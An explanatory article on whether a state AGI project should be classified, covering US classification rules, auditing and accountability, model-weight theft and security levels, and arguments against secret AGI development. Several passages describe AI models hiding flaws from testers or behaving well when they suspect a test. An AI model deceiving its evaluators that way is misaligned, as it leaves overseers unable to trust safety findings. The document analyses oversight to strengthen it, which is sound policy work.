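# Classification and outside scrutiny of state AGI projects

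## State AGI projects, classification and auditing

A state AGI project is a government-owned or government-directed effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Private companies lead AI development today, and outsiders can examine some of what they do. A government that took over or directed the work would have strong reasons to classify it. Classified information is legally restricted to people whom the state has vetted and who need it for their work, and anyone who leaks it can be punished. Most of the researchers and journalists who now examine AI companies would then have no lawful way to check what the project was doing.

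### Proposals and forecasts

The best-known official proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise Congress. The first of 32 recommendations in its annual report of November 19, 2024 was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) described a bipartisan desire in Washington at the time to outcompete China, but little interest in regulating AI companies.

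The commission envisioned its Manhattan Project-style AI initiative as contracts with companies rather than the government laboratory the name suggests. It asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign funded multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, according to a passage quoted in the forum thread *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024).

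Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had described a similar arrangement five months earlier in *The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He presented it more as a forecast than a recommendation. He predicted that some form of government AGI project would follow by 2027 or 2028, once officials understood how much military power was at stake. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and work in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility, a room or building secured for classified work), under extreme vetting and constant monitoring. Aschenbrenner doubted that the military would need to employ them. He expected the companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily in a joint venture with the government. Their relationship with it might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's with the Pentagon.

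He said much less about oversight. In a footnote he observed that Congress and even the Vice President had not known about the Manhattan Project, said that this should probably not happen again, and suggested that the Senate confirm the AGI project's key officials. He conceded that almost nobody had tried to figure out how the checks and balances would work.

Later work addresses the legal and practical side. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a single project under the direct control of the US executive and suggests the Defense Production Act as the legal route. The Act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts that the national defense requires, and it lets the President control the distribution of materials and services essential to that defense. If the President used it to reserve the necessary computing power for the government's project, nobody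 else could train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). This would be close to nationalization without a transfer of ownership, though it is uncertain whether the Act extends that far. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's work on how to set up and secure such a project, rests its case on espionage and claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company.

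*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes the forecast by pointing to electricity, explosives, steel and computing. Armies depend on all of them, yet the government is only a customer, and often not the largest one, because nationalizing an industry is costly and a state can keep its secrets without doing so. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept the idea of a national megaproject but want an open, civilian-led one modeled on the Apollo program. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer.

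For now, the customer model describes American practice better than Aschenbrenner's. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to run their AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. A June 2026 executive order added a voluntary government review of private models against a classified benchmark, which Hickok (2026) criticized as opaque in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*.

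The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump put under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in October 2026, is a task force that coordinates federal AI policy, not a project to build AI. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Press reports say its charter gives it 120 days to report on subjects such as cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* mentions no mandate to develop a model. The force could be mistaken for a development project because Trump had said he would base it on the Space Force, a branch of the military, and Clayton told the Wall Street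 Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The Justice Department's separate Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on November 5, 2026, coordinates law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

None of these proposals, critiques and news reports, the latest from November 2026, mentions a government that has declared a state AGI project. This is only weak evidence that no such project exists, because a government could keep one secret, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project.

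### How the United States classifies information

The general rules on classified information are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). *Exemption 1*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, identifies it as the governing order. Because the rules come from a president rather than Congress, a president can replace them, as Obama did when he revoked a 1995 order and its 2003 amendments.

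Under the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The US government must own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems. Finally, the official must reasonably expect that unauthorized disclosure would damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage.

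An AGI project could easily meet these conditions even if private firms did all the building, because the order covers information produced "by or for" the government. If a company trained a model under a defense contract of the kind that Aschenbrenner or the commission had in mind, the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so that whoever copies them has the model) would be information produced for the government. So would the algorithmic insights, the ideas and methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. A company that trains the same model with its own money and for its own customers falls outside the order unless the government takes control. Nuclear weapons data fall under a different law, the Atomic Energy Act, which treats them as secret from the moment they are created and which the order does not change.

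The amount of expected damage sets the level:

| Level | Damage that officials expect from unauthorized disclosure |
|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage to national security |
| Secret | Serious damage |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |

Under the order, officials must not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need to, and must choose the lower level if they have significant doubt about which level applies. The order also limits classification to ten years by default and up to twenty-five years for most information.

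A person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible (granted them a security clearance, in everyday terms), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a "need-to-know". The order defines need-to-know as a determination within the executive branch that the recipient requires the information to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function. This requirement does the most to keep out independent reviewers. Even a leading AI safety expert with a Top Secret clearance cannot see a particular program's test results unless an official decides that she needs them for a governmental function, and that official may work for the agency that runs the program.

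A special access program narrows access further. Under the order, only a handful of senior officials, such as the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, may create one, unless the President authorizes someone else. They must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal criteria for access are not enough to protect it, and they must keep the number of people with access reasonably small. AGI weights that a foreign intelligence service is determined to steal would be an obvious candidate. Officials could then hide what the program does even from people with the right clearance who work on related problems in the same building.

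Section 1.7 of the order bars officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person or agency, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not need protection. It also protects basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security" from classification. That clause would do little to keep a state AGI project's research unclassified, because the government would have justified the project on national security grounds.

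On paper, an official who stamped a failed safety test Top Secret to hide the failure would break the rules and could face sanctions, up to removal. But the ban is hard to enforce because it depends on the official's motive. A report of a failed safety test usually also contains something an adversary could use, such as a description of how to make the model misbehave. An official can classify the report for that reason and stay within the rules, even if the official also wants to hide the failure. The order lets people who already hold the information challenge its classification, with protection against retaliation and an appeal to a panel of officials from six parts of the executive branch. But outsiders cannot challenge a document they do not know exists, and if they file a request under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency may withhold whatever it has properly classified. The order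 creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, and an agency head who loses before the panel can appeal to the President while the information stays secret.

Officials also over-classify by honest mistake, keeping information secret when its release would do no real harm to national security. An Air Force notice summarized by ExecutiveGov attributes high error rates and frequent over-classification to a system in which hundreds of officials hold classification authority and work with outdated software. Lauren Harper argues in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that over-classification deprives the public and lawmakers of the means to judge whether government conduct is lawful, effective or worth its cost.

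### Other ways of keeping things quiet

AI companies already keep a great deal secret. This is legally quite different from classification, though people sometimes speak of it as classification on a smaller scale. For example, a laboratory might find a way to train a model at half the usual cost.

A laboratory may choose not to publish a method, which only means that outsiders have to guess at it. If an employee mentions the method at a conference, the laboratory's remedy depends on what the employee promised in their contract. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that companies were keeping proprietary the kind of key algorithmic ideas they had published only a couple of years earlier.

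The laboratory may also protect the method as a trade secret, which means taking reasonable steps to keep it confidential so that the law will help against anyone who steals it. The company still decides whom to tell, and it can show the method to an auditor under a nondisclosure agreement without government approval. Companies routinely share confidential information this way with financial auditors, possible buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems.

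Cybersecurity is the set of technical and physical measures that keep intruders away from files, and it can protect files with any legal status or none. A company can guard its model weights very well and still let chosen outsiders study them on its premises. An intelligence service may steal a file that a government has classified Top Secret, since classification alone does not prevent a break-in.

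If the method is classified, the laboratory can no longer decide for itself who sees it. It may not show the method to an auditor without both a clearance and a need to know, even if everyone at the laboratory wants to, and a scientist who explains it to a journalist risks prosecution as well as dismissal. Most published arguments for a state AGI project are about theft. They bear directly on cybersecurity, but justifying classification takes a further argument.

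### What an audit is, and what accountability is

An external audit is a check of a developer's claims by outsiders with access to non-public information. The fullest treatment for AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), calls for "deep, secure access" to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. It grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, which Brundage and colleagues regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company, but they consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible for anyone.

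Brundage and colleagues' proposal is for private companies, and two of its assumptions fail for a classified government program. The first is that the auditor can publish a redacted summary and give the full report to a board or a regulator. In a state project, the government runs the program, decides what the auditor may publish and may be the only regulator. The second is that money is the main threat to an auditor's independence. An auditor paid by the company may go easy on it, so they recommend disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods between industry and audit jobs. A cleared auditor's dependence is more basic, because it cannot examine the program without the government's permission.

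An audit also achieves little unless somebody acts on it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens kept the definition narrow on purpose, because people use "accountability" as a compliment for any institution they like. His *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates that use, accountability as a virtue, from accountability as a mechanism, which is the sense that applies to audits.

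Transparency alone does not meet Bovens's test for accountability, because an agency can publish a great deal without having to answer questions about it. Briefing a committee that can do nothing afterwards also fails, since he thinks the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely providing information. The consequences need not be formal, and the forum need not impose them itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices usually cannot order anyone to do anything, but they expose waste or misconduct, and parliament then presses the minister, who presses the agency.

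Secrecy cuts into this chain at several points, which leads to five questions about any reviewer of a classified AGI project.

1. Can the reviewer see what matters? An actor has to inform the forum about its conduct, and a reviewer who receives the project's summary of its safety tests, but not the logs or the model, has to take the summary on trust.
2. Can the reviewer understand it? A forum has to be able to question whether an explanation is adequate, and a retired judge with every clearance may read the logs and still miss that the model behaved well only because it had recognized the test.
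3. Can the reviewer keep the post after criticizing? Passing judgement is worth little if it can happen only once, as it would for an inspector who calls a model unsafe in March and finds in April that the agency has withdrawn her clearance.
4. Can the reviewer tell anyone outside? Most reviewers rely on somebody else to impose consequences, so one who may report only to the director of the project has nowhere to turn if the director disagrees.
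5. Can the reviewer change a decision in time? A committee that learns of a dangerous flaw six months after the project put the model to work on military networks can assign blame, but it cannot prevent what has already happened.

The fifth question goes further than Bovens, who treated accountability as inherently a matter of explaining conduct after the fact, although he added that officials who expect an unfavorable verdict often adjust their plans beforehand, and that some forums can veto or amend a decision. In most public business the next minister can still learn something from a late verdict, but AI development moves faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. The second question also goes somewhat beyond Bovens, who assumed that a court or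 an audit office would understand the accounts put before it.

Bovens also described "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a policy that outsiders cannot tell who is answerable for what. A joint venture between the state and several companies would make this worse. In a special access program, the participants themselves may not know who else had a part in a decision, and an agency and its contractors can blame each other.

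The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, oversees the classification system. Under the Obama administration's order, it has reasonably good access to secret programs but is poorly suited to scrutinizing a state AGI project in other respects. Its director has a right of access to special access programs, but an agency head may limit that access to the director and one employee or, for extraordinarily sensitive programs, to the director alone. One person would have great difficulty assessing the safety of a frontier AI system, and the office's job is to check that agencies follow secrecy rules, whatever the secrets contain. The Archivist appoints the director with the President's approval, and the order provides no fixed term or protection against dismissal. The director reports to the President at least once a year and reports violations to the head of the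 agency concerned, who decides what corrective steps, if any, are appropriate.

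## The security case for classifying an AGI project

The main reason to classify an AGI project would be to stop a rival state from stealing it. The full argument has five premises:

1. Well-resourced states will try to steal the work.
2. Model weights and algorithmic insights carry most of its value.
3. Theft would erase the project's lead or spread a dangerous capability.
4. Only state-grade measures, the kind governments use to guard their own secrets, can stop the theft.
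5. Classification is a necessary part of those measures.

The first four are reasons for strong security. Only the fifth is a reason to make the work legally secret.

### Will states try to steal it?

RAND, an American policy research organization, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

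The public record on AI models is more limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Being able to use a model is much less valuable than having a copy of its weights.

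The boldest claims come from *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, who interviewed more than 100 specialists. Lab insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that he said went unfixed for months. One gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights off its servers undetected. The Harrises also claim, in line with a former defense official's assessment, that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading labs.

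The Harrises name none of these people, and asterisks replace some passages of their published text, so readers cannot check much of this. The OpenAI flaws are evidence that theft was possible, not that it happened. The Harrises say "we should assume" that China already knows every American lab's algorithmic secrets, which is sensible when designing a security plan but isn't a finding. The case for strong security doesn't depend on that assumption, because states have the means and an obvious motive to steal.

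### What would a thief gain?

Someone who copies a model's weights avoids most of the cost of making it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model costs a fraction of a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure fixed before training, but might infer it from the weights.

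Algorithmic insights are easier to leak. *America's Superintelligence Project* cites researchers who said that a single insight can make training a frontier model ten times more efficient, and that one expert can explain it to another in ten minutes. Its best public evidence is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that improved its computing efficiency more than tenfold by combining three conceptually simple techniques. But DeepSeek also published those techniques. Rivals discover insights too, so secrecy protects an insight only until somebody else finds it.

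Secrecy can sometimes delay a rival for long enough to matter. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts how physicists withheld a 1940 measurement indicating that graphite would work very well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. The physicists had kept the result quiet voluntarily, before the government classified anything about the bomb.

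The Harrises argue that a country whose weights are stolen instantly loses its lead in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It could even fall behind, since the thief would have both sides' discoveries and an unspent budget. But they concede that the victim could stay ahead overall if it had more computing power to run the model, since chips can't be copied over a network.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted version at scale. Unlike a developer, the thief would not risk lawsuits or its reputation by doing so. This is a strong reason to protect a model that could help people build weapons, even for a country with no lead to lose in an AI race. The reason is much weaker for a model no more capable than those anyone can already download.

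### How hard is theft to stop?

RAND defines five security levels for AI systems, based on the attackers each level can withstand. The wording below follows RAND and the summary in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

| Level | What the system can withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals, with moderate effort or no particular target |
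| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions |

The definition of SL5 is deliberately cautious. It requires only that someone could "plausibly" claim the system would stop these attacks, whereas the definitions of the lower levels use "likely".

The early levels are mostly good practice. SL1 includes multifactor login, and SL2 keeps weights on servers and off employees' own devices. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, guards sweep the premises for planted devices, and the organization runs a program to detect insider threats.

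RAND recommends work on three harder measures against the strongest states. The first is a physical limit on how much data can leave the devices or networks that hold the weights. Frontier models take up terabytes, so a thief with a slow connection would need a long time to copy one. The others are special hardware that lets people run a model without reading its weights, and completely isolated networks for training and research. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop and deploy.

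AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes an attack of this kind, in which hackers might work on the network while spies recruit employees, logistics teams tamper with hardware before it arrives, and other specialists study the building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the model. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told the magazine that a project would need SL5 only if it was important enough for a capable rival to make stealing it a top priority. A state AGI project in a race with China would surely meet that condition.

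AI companies are well short of this. *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centers and model weights, estimated that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Anthropic's security standard for its more dangerous models covered criminals, insiders and untargeted state hacking, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The company expected to need a higher standard against theft by state-level adversaries.

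Several groups are trying to close the gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an effort to enable American labs to adopt SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, though it expects that on the default path AI will automate much of AI research before SL5 is in place. A first draft of an SL5 standard adapts the US government's general catalog of security controls. According to MATS, a research training program, the draft marks where private measures may fall short and government may have to help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort, and IFP, a think tank, lists the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Energy among the agencies to involve.

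Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness, thinks a private company probably cannot withstand the full force of Chinese espionage without extensive help from the intelligence agencies. This seems right. The Harrises point out that the standards for shielding a building against eavesdropping on its electromagnetic emissions are classified, so data center designers have to work with people who know them. But the government can help a company build a shielded room without classifying the research inside it. The Harrises even ask officials to declassify threat information faster, because the labs don't know what threats they face.

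### What does classification add?

Classifying an AGI project adds vetting. Government investigators look through an applicant's criminal and financial records, interview friends and relatives, and sometimes use a polygraph. *America's Superintelligence Project* argues for a very secure project but criticizes this process. Security professionals told the Harrises that Top Secret vetting is too slow and misses obvious information, such as a criminal record in a county where the applicant used to live. For data center staff, they think a good private provider could do a better job much faster.

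Criminal penalties are a clearer gain. Stealing trade secrets is already a crime, but classification exposes a much wider range of leaks to prosecution. It probably deters an employee who might otherwise boast at a party or sell a secret. It will do less to deter a foreign hacker out of reach of American courts, or a researcher whom Chinese officials have threatened and whose parents are in China. The Harrises describe this kind of pressure at length. Prosecutors also hesitate to bring charges, because a trial can reveal more secrets. Mark and Scher note that agencies often deal with leakers through internal discipline instead.

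Counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies, requires the government's help, but the research doesn't have to be classified. Agencies can warn a company about a suspected spy, or test its defenses, while its work remains a trade secret. Many internal controls don't require classification either. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA began monitoring its staff closely for unusual behavior and requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks, according to AI Frontiers. A private lab could do both. The NSA needed these controls even though its work was already classified, because Snowden had a clearance.

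Classification would make recruiting much harder. By some measures, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and an ordinary background check can take months or years. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. The Harrises are more optimistic, because many researchers consider the work a calling. They would also expand a program that lets American national laboratories employ foreigners and give them limited access to secrets.

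Classification would also slow the exchange of ideas inside the project. Researchers improve models partly by learning from one another's failures, and need-to-know rules would hide many of those failures from them. The Harrises acknowledge that security can slow research, and that losing the race because of slower research would be as bad as losing it to theft. Nevo answers that only small groups would have to accept the strictest conditions, since most lab work doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's full weights.

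That works for weights but not for algorithmic insights. RAND points out that many more people need to know a model's architecture than need access to its weights, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers making the model cheaper to run. If a lab has strong technical barriers around the weights and lets only a few people near them, classifying the weights adds little protection and little burden. Classifying insights would add more protection, because technical barriers can't stop people from talking to each other, but it would restrict nearly everyone who does the research.

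### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was about as secret as a project in a democracy can be. Los Alamos, its weapons laboratory in New Mexico, appeared on no maps, and scientists' families arrived under code names. AI Frontiers reports that the project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, that the FBI checked their backgrounds, and that officials monitored their communications with the outside world.

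Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, both passed information about the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence. The Soviet Union tested a very similar bomb in August 1949. Fuchs confessed in 1950, and Hall was never prosecuted. During the war, most members of Congress did not know what the Manhattan Project was, though they voted to fund it.

The secrecy therefore kept information from the overseer but not from the rival, and this was not just bad luck. A spy has already decided to break the rules, so need-to-know restrictions stop him only if they physically keep him away from the secret. A senator usually respects the restrictions, and anyone with a legitimate reason to ask questions is easier to keep out than a determined spy who already works there.

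The success of two spies doesn't prove classification useless, since without it Moscow might not have needed spies at all. Secrecy may have delayed the Soviet bomb, and it may also have denied useful information to Germany. But Fuchs and Hall stole ideas and designs, which a person can memorize and which resemble algorithmic insights much more than they resemble terabytes of weights. Their example is therefore most discouraging for algorithmic insights, the information that classification is supposed to protect best.

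### How could classification reach private research?

The simplest way to classify a company's AGI work is by contract, because the executive order on classification already covers information produced for the government. A contract avoids most constitutional problems, since the company and its employees agree to the secrecy. But it binds only those who sign, so a university group that discovers the same method on its own can publish it.

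The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 closed this gap for nuclear weapons. It automatically makes all data on their design, manufacture or use secret, even when an academic or a private company with no government contract produces the data. Lawyers call such data "born secret". Congress loosened the Act in 1954 so that scientists could share some of the information with industry and develop civilian nuclear power.

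Mark and Scher consider the Act as a model for AI research. They conclude that no agency now has the authority to classify private AI research this way, and that Congress would have to grant it, because courts expect Congress to authorize such consequential rules. They also expect enforcement to be harder than for nuclear weapons, because bomb-makers need rare materials and the barriers to AI development are much lower.

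The larger obstacle is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts presume that a prior restraint, meaning a government ban imposed before publication, is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court allowed newspapers to publish a classified Defense Department study. The government has to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and classification alone is not enough to prove this.

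Only one court has directly considered whether the government can stop the press from publishing born-secret information. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal district court in Wisconsin blocked a magazine from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter on the same subject, which made the order pointless, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

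AI research would be harder to restrain legally than a bomb design. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case in which a district court treated a researcher's encryption code as speech. Academic work would probably have the strongest protection and commercial work somewhat less. Writing in September 2025, they also saw no demonstration of AI's destructive power comparable to the evidence for nuclear weapons. A disaster or a convincing test result would strengthen the government's argument.

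A born-secret law on AI would have the strongest legal basis for model weights and the weakest for ideas, but companies can already guard weights with technical measures and can't guard ideas that way.

### Which information should be secret?

"The project" covers at least five kinds of information, and the security case is not equally good for all of them.

The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights. They are valuable and dangerous, few people need to handle them directly, and they probably aren't protected speech. Even so, most of the protection comes from isolated networks and software that prevents copying. The same software could let outside reviewers do serious testing on a model without being able to steal its weights.

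The argument supports selective, temporary secrecy for algorithmic insights. A method that makes training ten times cheaper is worth hiding from a rival for as long as the rival is unlikely to find it. Most insights are smaller, and some are already published. Classifying all of them would burden every researcher to protect a few ideas, and espionage at Los Alamos suggests that a spy might get those anyway.

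Capability results, which measure what a model can do, are useful to a rival but don't show how to build the model. A high score on a mathematics test reveals that the project's methods worked, and perhaps that they are worth stealing. Officials have a better reason to withhold a result that identifies a weakness in a particular country's defenses or shows how to carry out an attack. They could usually leave out those details and still publish the model's general level of capability.

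The case for classification based on theft is weakest for safety findings. A rival that learns that a project's model deceives its testers gains no new capability and may become more careful with its own models. The exceptions are specific findings, such as instructions for disabling a model's safeguards or a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. Broad secrecy about safety findings would also hide the problems outsiders most need to know about, which is part of former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's reply to the whole security case.

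Facts about the program include its existence, budget, size, legal authority and leadership. Some of these matter to security. The Harrises worry that public records could expose sensitive details of a data center. A floor plan would help a saboteur, but the total budget or the name of the official who can order a training run to stop would not. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project, while still protecting the weapon's design. Congress needs at least this much information to decide whether an AGI project is too large or who should be in charge of it.

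## The case against building AGI in secret

Most people who argue against a secret AGI project would still guard the model weights closely for security. They object to hiding how capable the systems are, what the tests found, and who decides what to do about a bad result. They make three independent arguments. Secrecy could make the AI less safe, give a few insiders power over everyone else, and lead the insiders themselves to misjudge what they are doing.

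### Fewer people looking for flaws

The safety argument comes mainly from Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, who now leads a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. He made it in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. It has four premises:

1. The project's leaders will keep AGI secret for months while they use it to automate their own research.
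2. During that time only a few dozen people will be responsible for checking whether the AI is trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials will decide which warnings to take seriously.
3. The AI will try to hide some of its flaws, and a single flaw of this kind could be catastrophic.
4. Many more qualified people outside the project would catch flaws that the insiders miss.

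Kokotajlo had in mind a company working with the White House. Even in that case, he expected the White House to hesitate to bring in outside experts, because each one might leak. In a state AGI project, classification would make the first two premises almost certain.

The third premise depends on why a flaw goes unnoticed. Developers can find faults in code an AI writes, but an AI that has picked up goals they did not intend may have a reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test. Kokotajlo compares this with rocketry. SpaceX can simulate a launch using well-understood physics, yet some of its rockets still blow up, and its engineers then find the mistake and try again. AI developers have no comparable theory of which goals a training process will produce, and they can't reliably measure those goals afterwards.

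The fourth premise has the least evidence behind it. Kokotajlo claims that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the study of the models, but that figure is a guess, and adding people doesn't always lead to more discoveries. The recent experience of METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, supports him. METR wrote a report on the risk of AI companies losing control of their systems, using confidential answers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. A METR researcher wrote in Planned Obsolescence that "a whole host of new considerations" came up once the companies had finished their redactions and the group could talk to more of its peers. The researcher doesn't say whether any of them changed the report's conclusions.

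Kokotajlo's remedy would apply once a company's AI reached a certain score on agreed tests. The company would then have to publish its best internal results and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would also have to publish a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) and let its employees criticize it in public without clearing their comments first. It would not have to publish the model weights.

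### What openness would give away

Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because rivals would race harder if a leading developer announced its progress, and the winner might be whoever cut the most corners. He changed his mind because he came to believe rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that the Chinese government would find out what American labs were doing even if the American public didn't. He also expects officials to exaggerate the harm of publishing. A government that has already stolen information gains little from reading it in a report, and an argument for why a model is safe won't help anyone train a better one.

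One commenter on the essay replied that China isn't the only rival. American companies probably don't spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they would learn a lot from the disclosures. Test scores and employees' accounts would help competitors choose the right research and raise very large investments. Competitors could also train their own models on the better model's output. The commenter suspected that the real disagreement was about how much this would speed competitors up, and worried about misuse, since AI labs don't currently give academics models without safeguards.

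The replies moved the discussion from one company to all of them. No company will want to publish alone, but a rule could bind every American company. It would then matter whether a company spends more on safety when its domestic competitors are far behind. Industry insiders and investors also mostly know what is happening already, while the public can dismiss the same rumors as hype. The commenter conceded that monitoring could work well against misuse if each researcher had only limited use of the model and people read about one in a thousand transcripts. The commenter ended up sympathetic to the idea that transparency would increase spending on safety, but still saw a 2 to 20 percent chance that public pressure would reduce it.

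Nobody in the exchange measured the speedup, so the disagreement rests on guesses. Publication by a state AGI project would help few domestic competitors if the government had already absorbed the leading companies. But Kokotajlo's point about China weakens as the project's security improves, because publication reveals more when spies haven't already stolen the information. A project that had reached SL5 would have more to lose than today's labs from publishing its scores and methods, though its safety case would still reveal little.

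Chessen and Martell argue that a secret military project could provoke the militarized race with China that the United States wants to avoid, and that China might win because the race depends on building power plants and data centers quickly. They think a program presented as peaceful science would carry less risk of conflict. This is plausible, but Chinese officials might not believe that the program was peaceful.

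### A few people deciding for everyone

The power argument would still matter if the AI worked perfectly. It assumes that whoever directs the most capable AI could do things other institutions could not resist, that secrecy would leave very few people directing it, and that even decent people in that position would be tempted to abuse it. In an example from the AI Futures Project essay, leaders who had made reckless decisions might fear a trial if they gave up control, and so ask their AI how to avoid one.

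The insiders would also decide non-technical questions, such as whether the security team could use the AI to identify employees who were leaking, whether the AI should ever lie for the greater good, and whose side it should take if the government and the company disagreed. Kokotajlo expects a project's leaders to bring in the President even if their own motives are bad. A President who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who had already been told that it must be kept from China would probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

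Supporters of a state project can reply that voters elected the President, unlike any company's chief executive. Citizens already let elected governments keep war plans and spy networks secret. By this reasoning, moving AGI from a company to the state makes it more legitimate, even if the public sees less. This is a good argument for preferring a state project to an equally secret private one.

A president's election is a weaker argument for secrecy than it may seem, because it gives the president limited powers and relies on other people to enforce the limits. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, writes in Just Security that Congress has too few staff and too little expertise to oversee classified work well, and that courts largely defer to the executive on national security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says it had to go to court several times to make public even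 the most basic rules of American mass surveillance. Voters can punish a president for a bad secret decision only if they learn about it, and they may learn too late to undo it.

Secrecy could also turn the public against AI. Chessen and Martell point to nuclear power, which they say has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost the public's trust, partly because people associated it with nuclear weapons. They expect a secret, centralized AGI project to make people similarly suspicious of AI in general.

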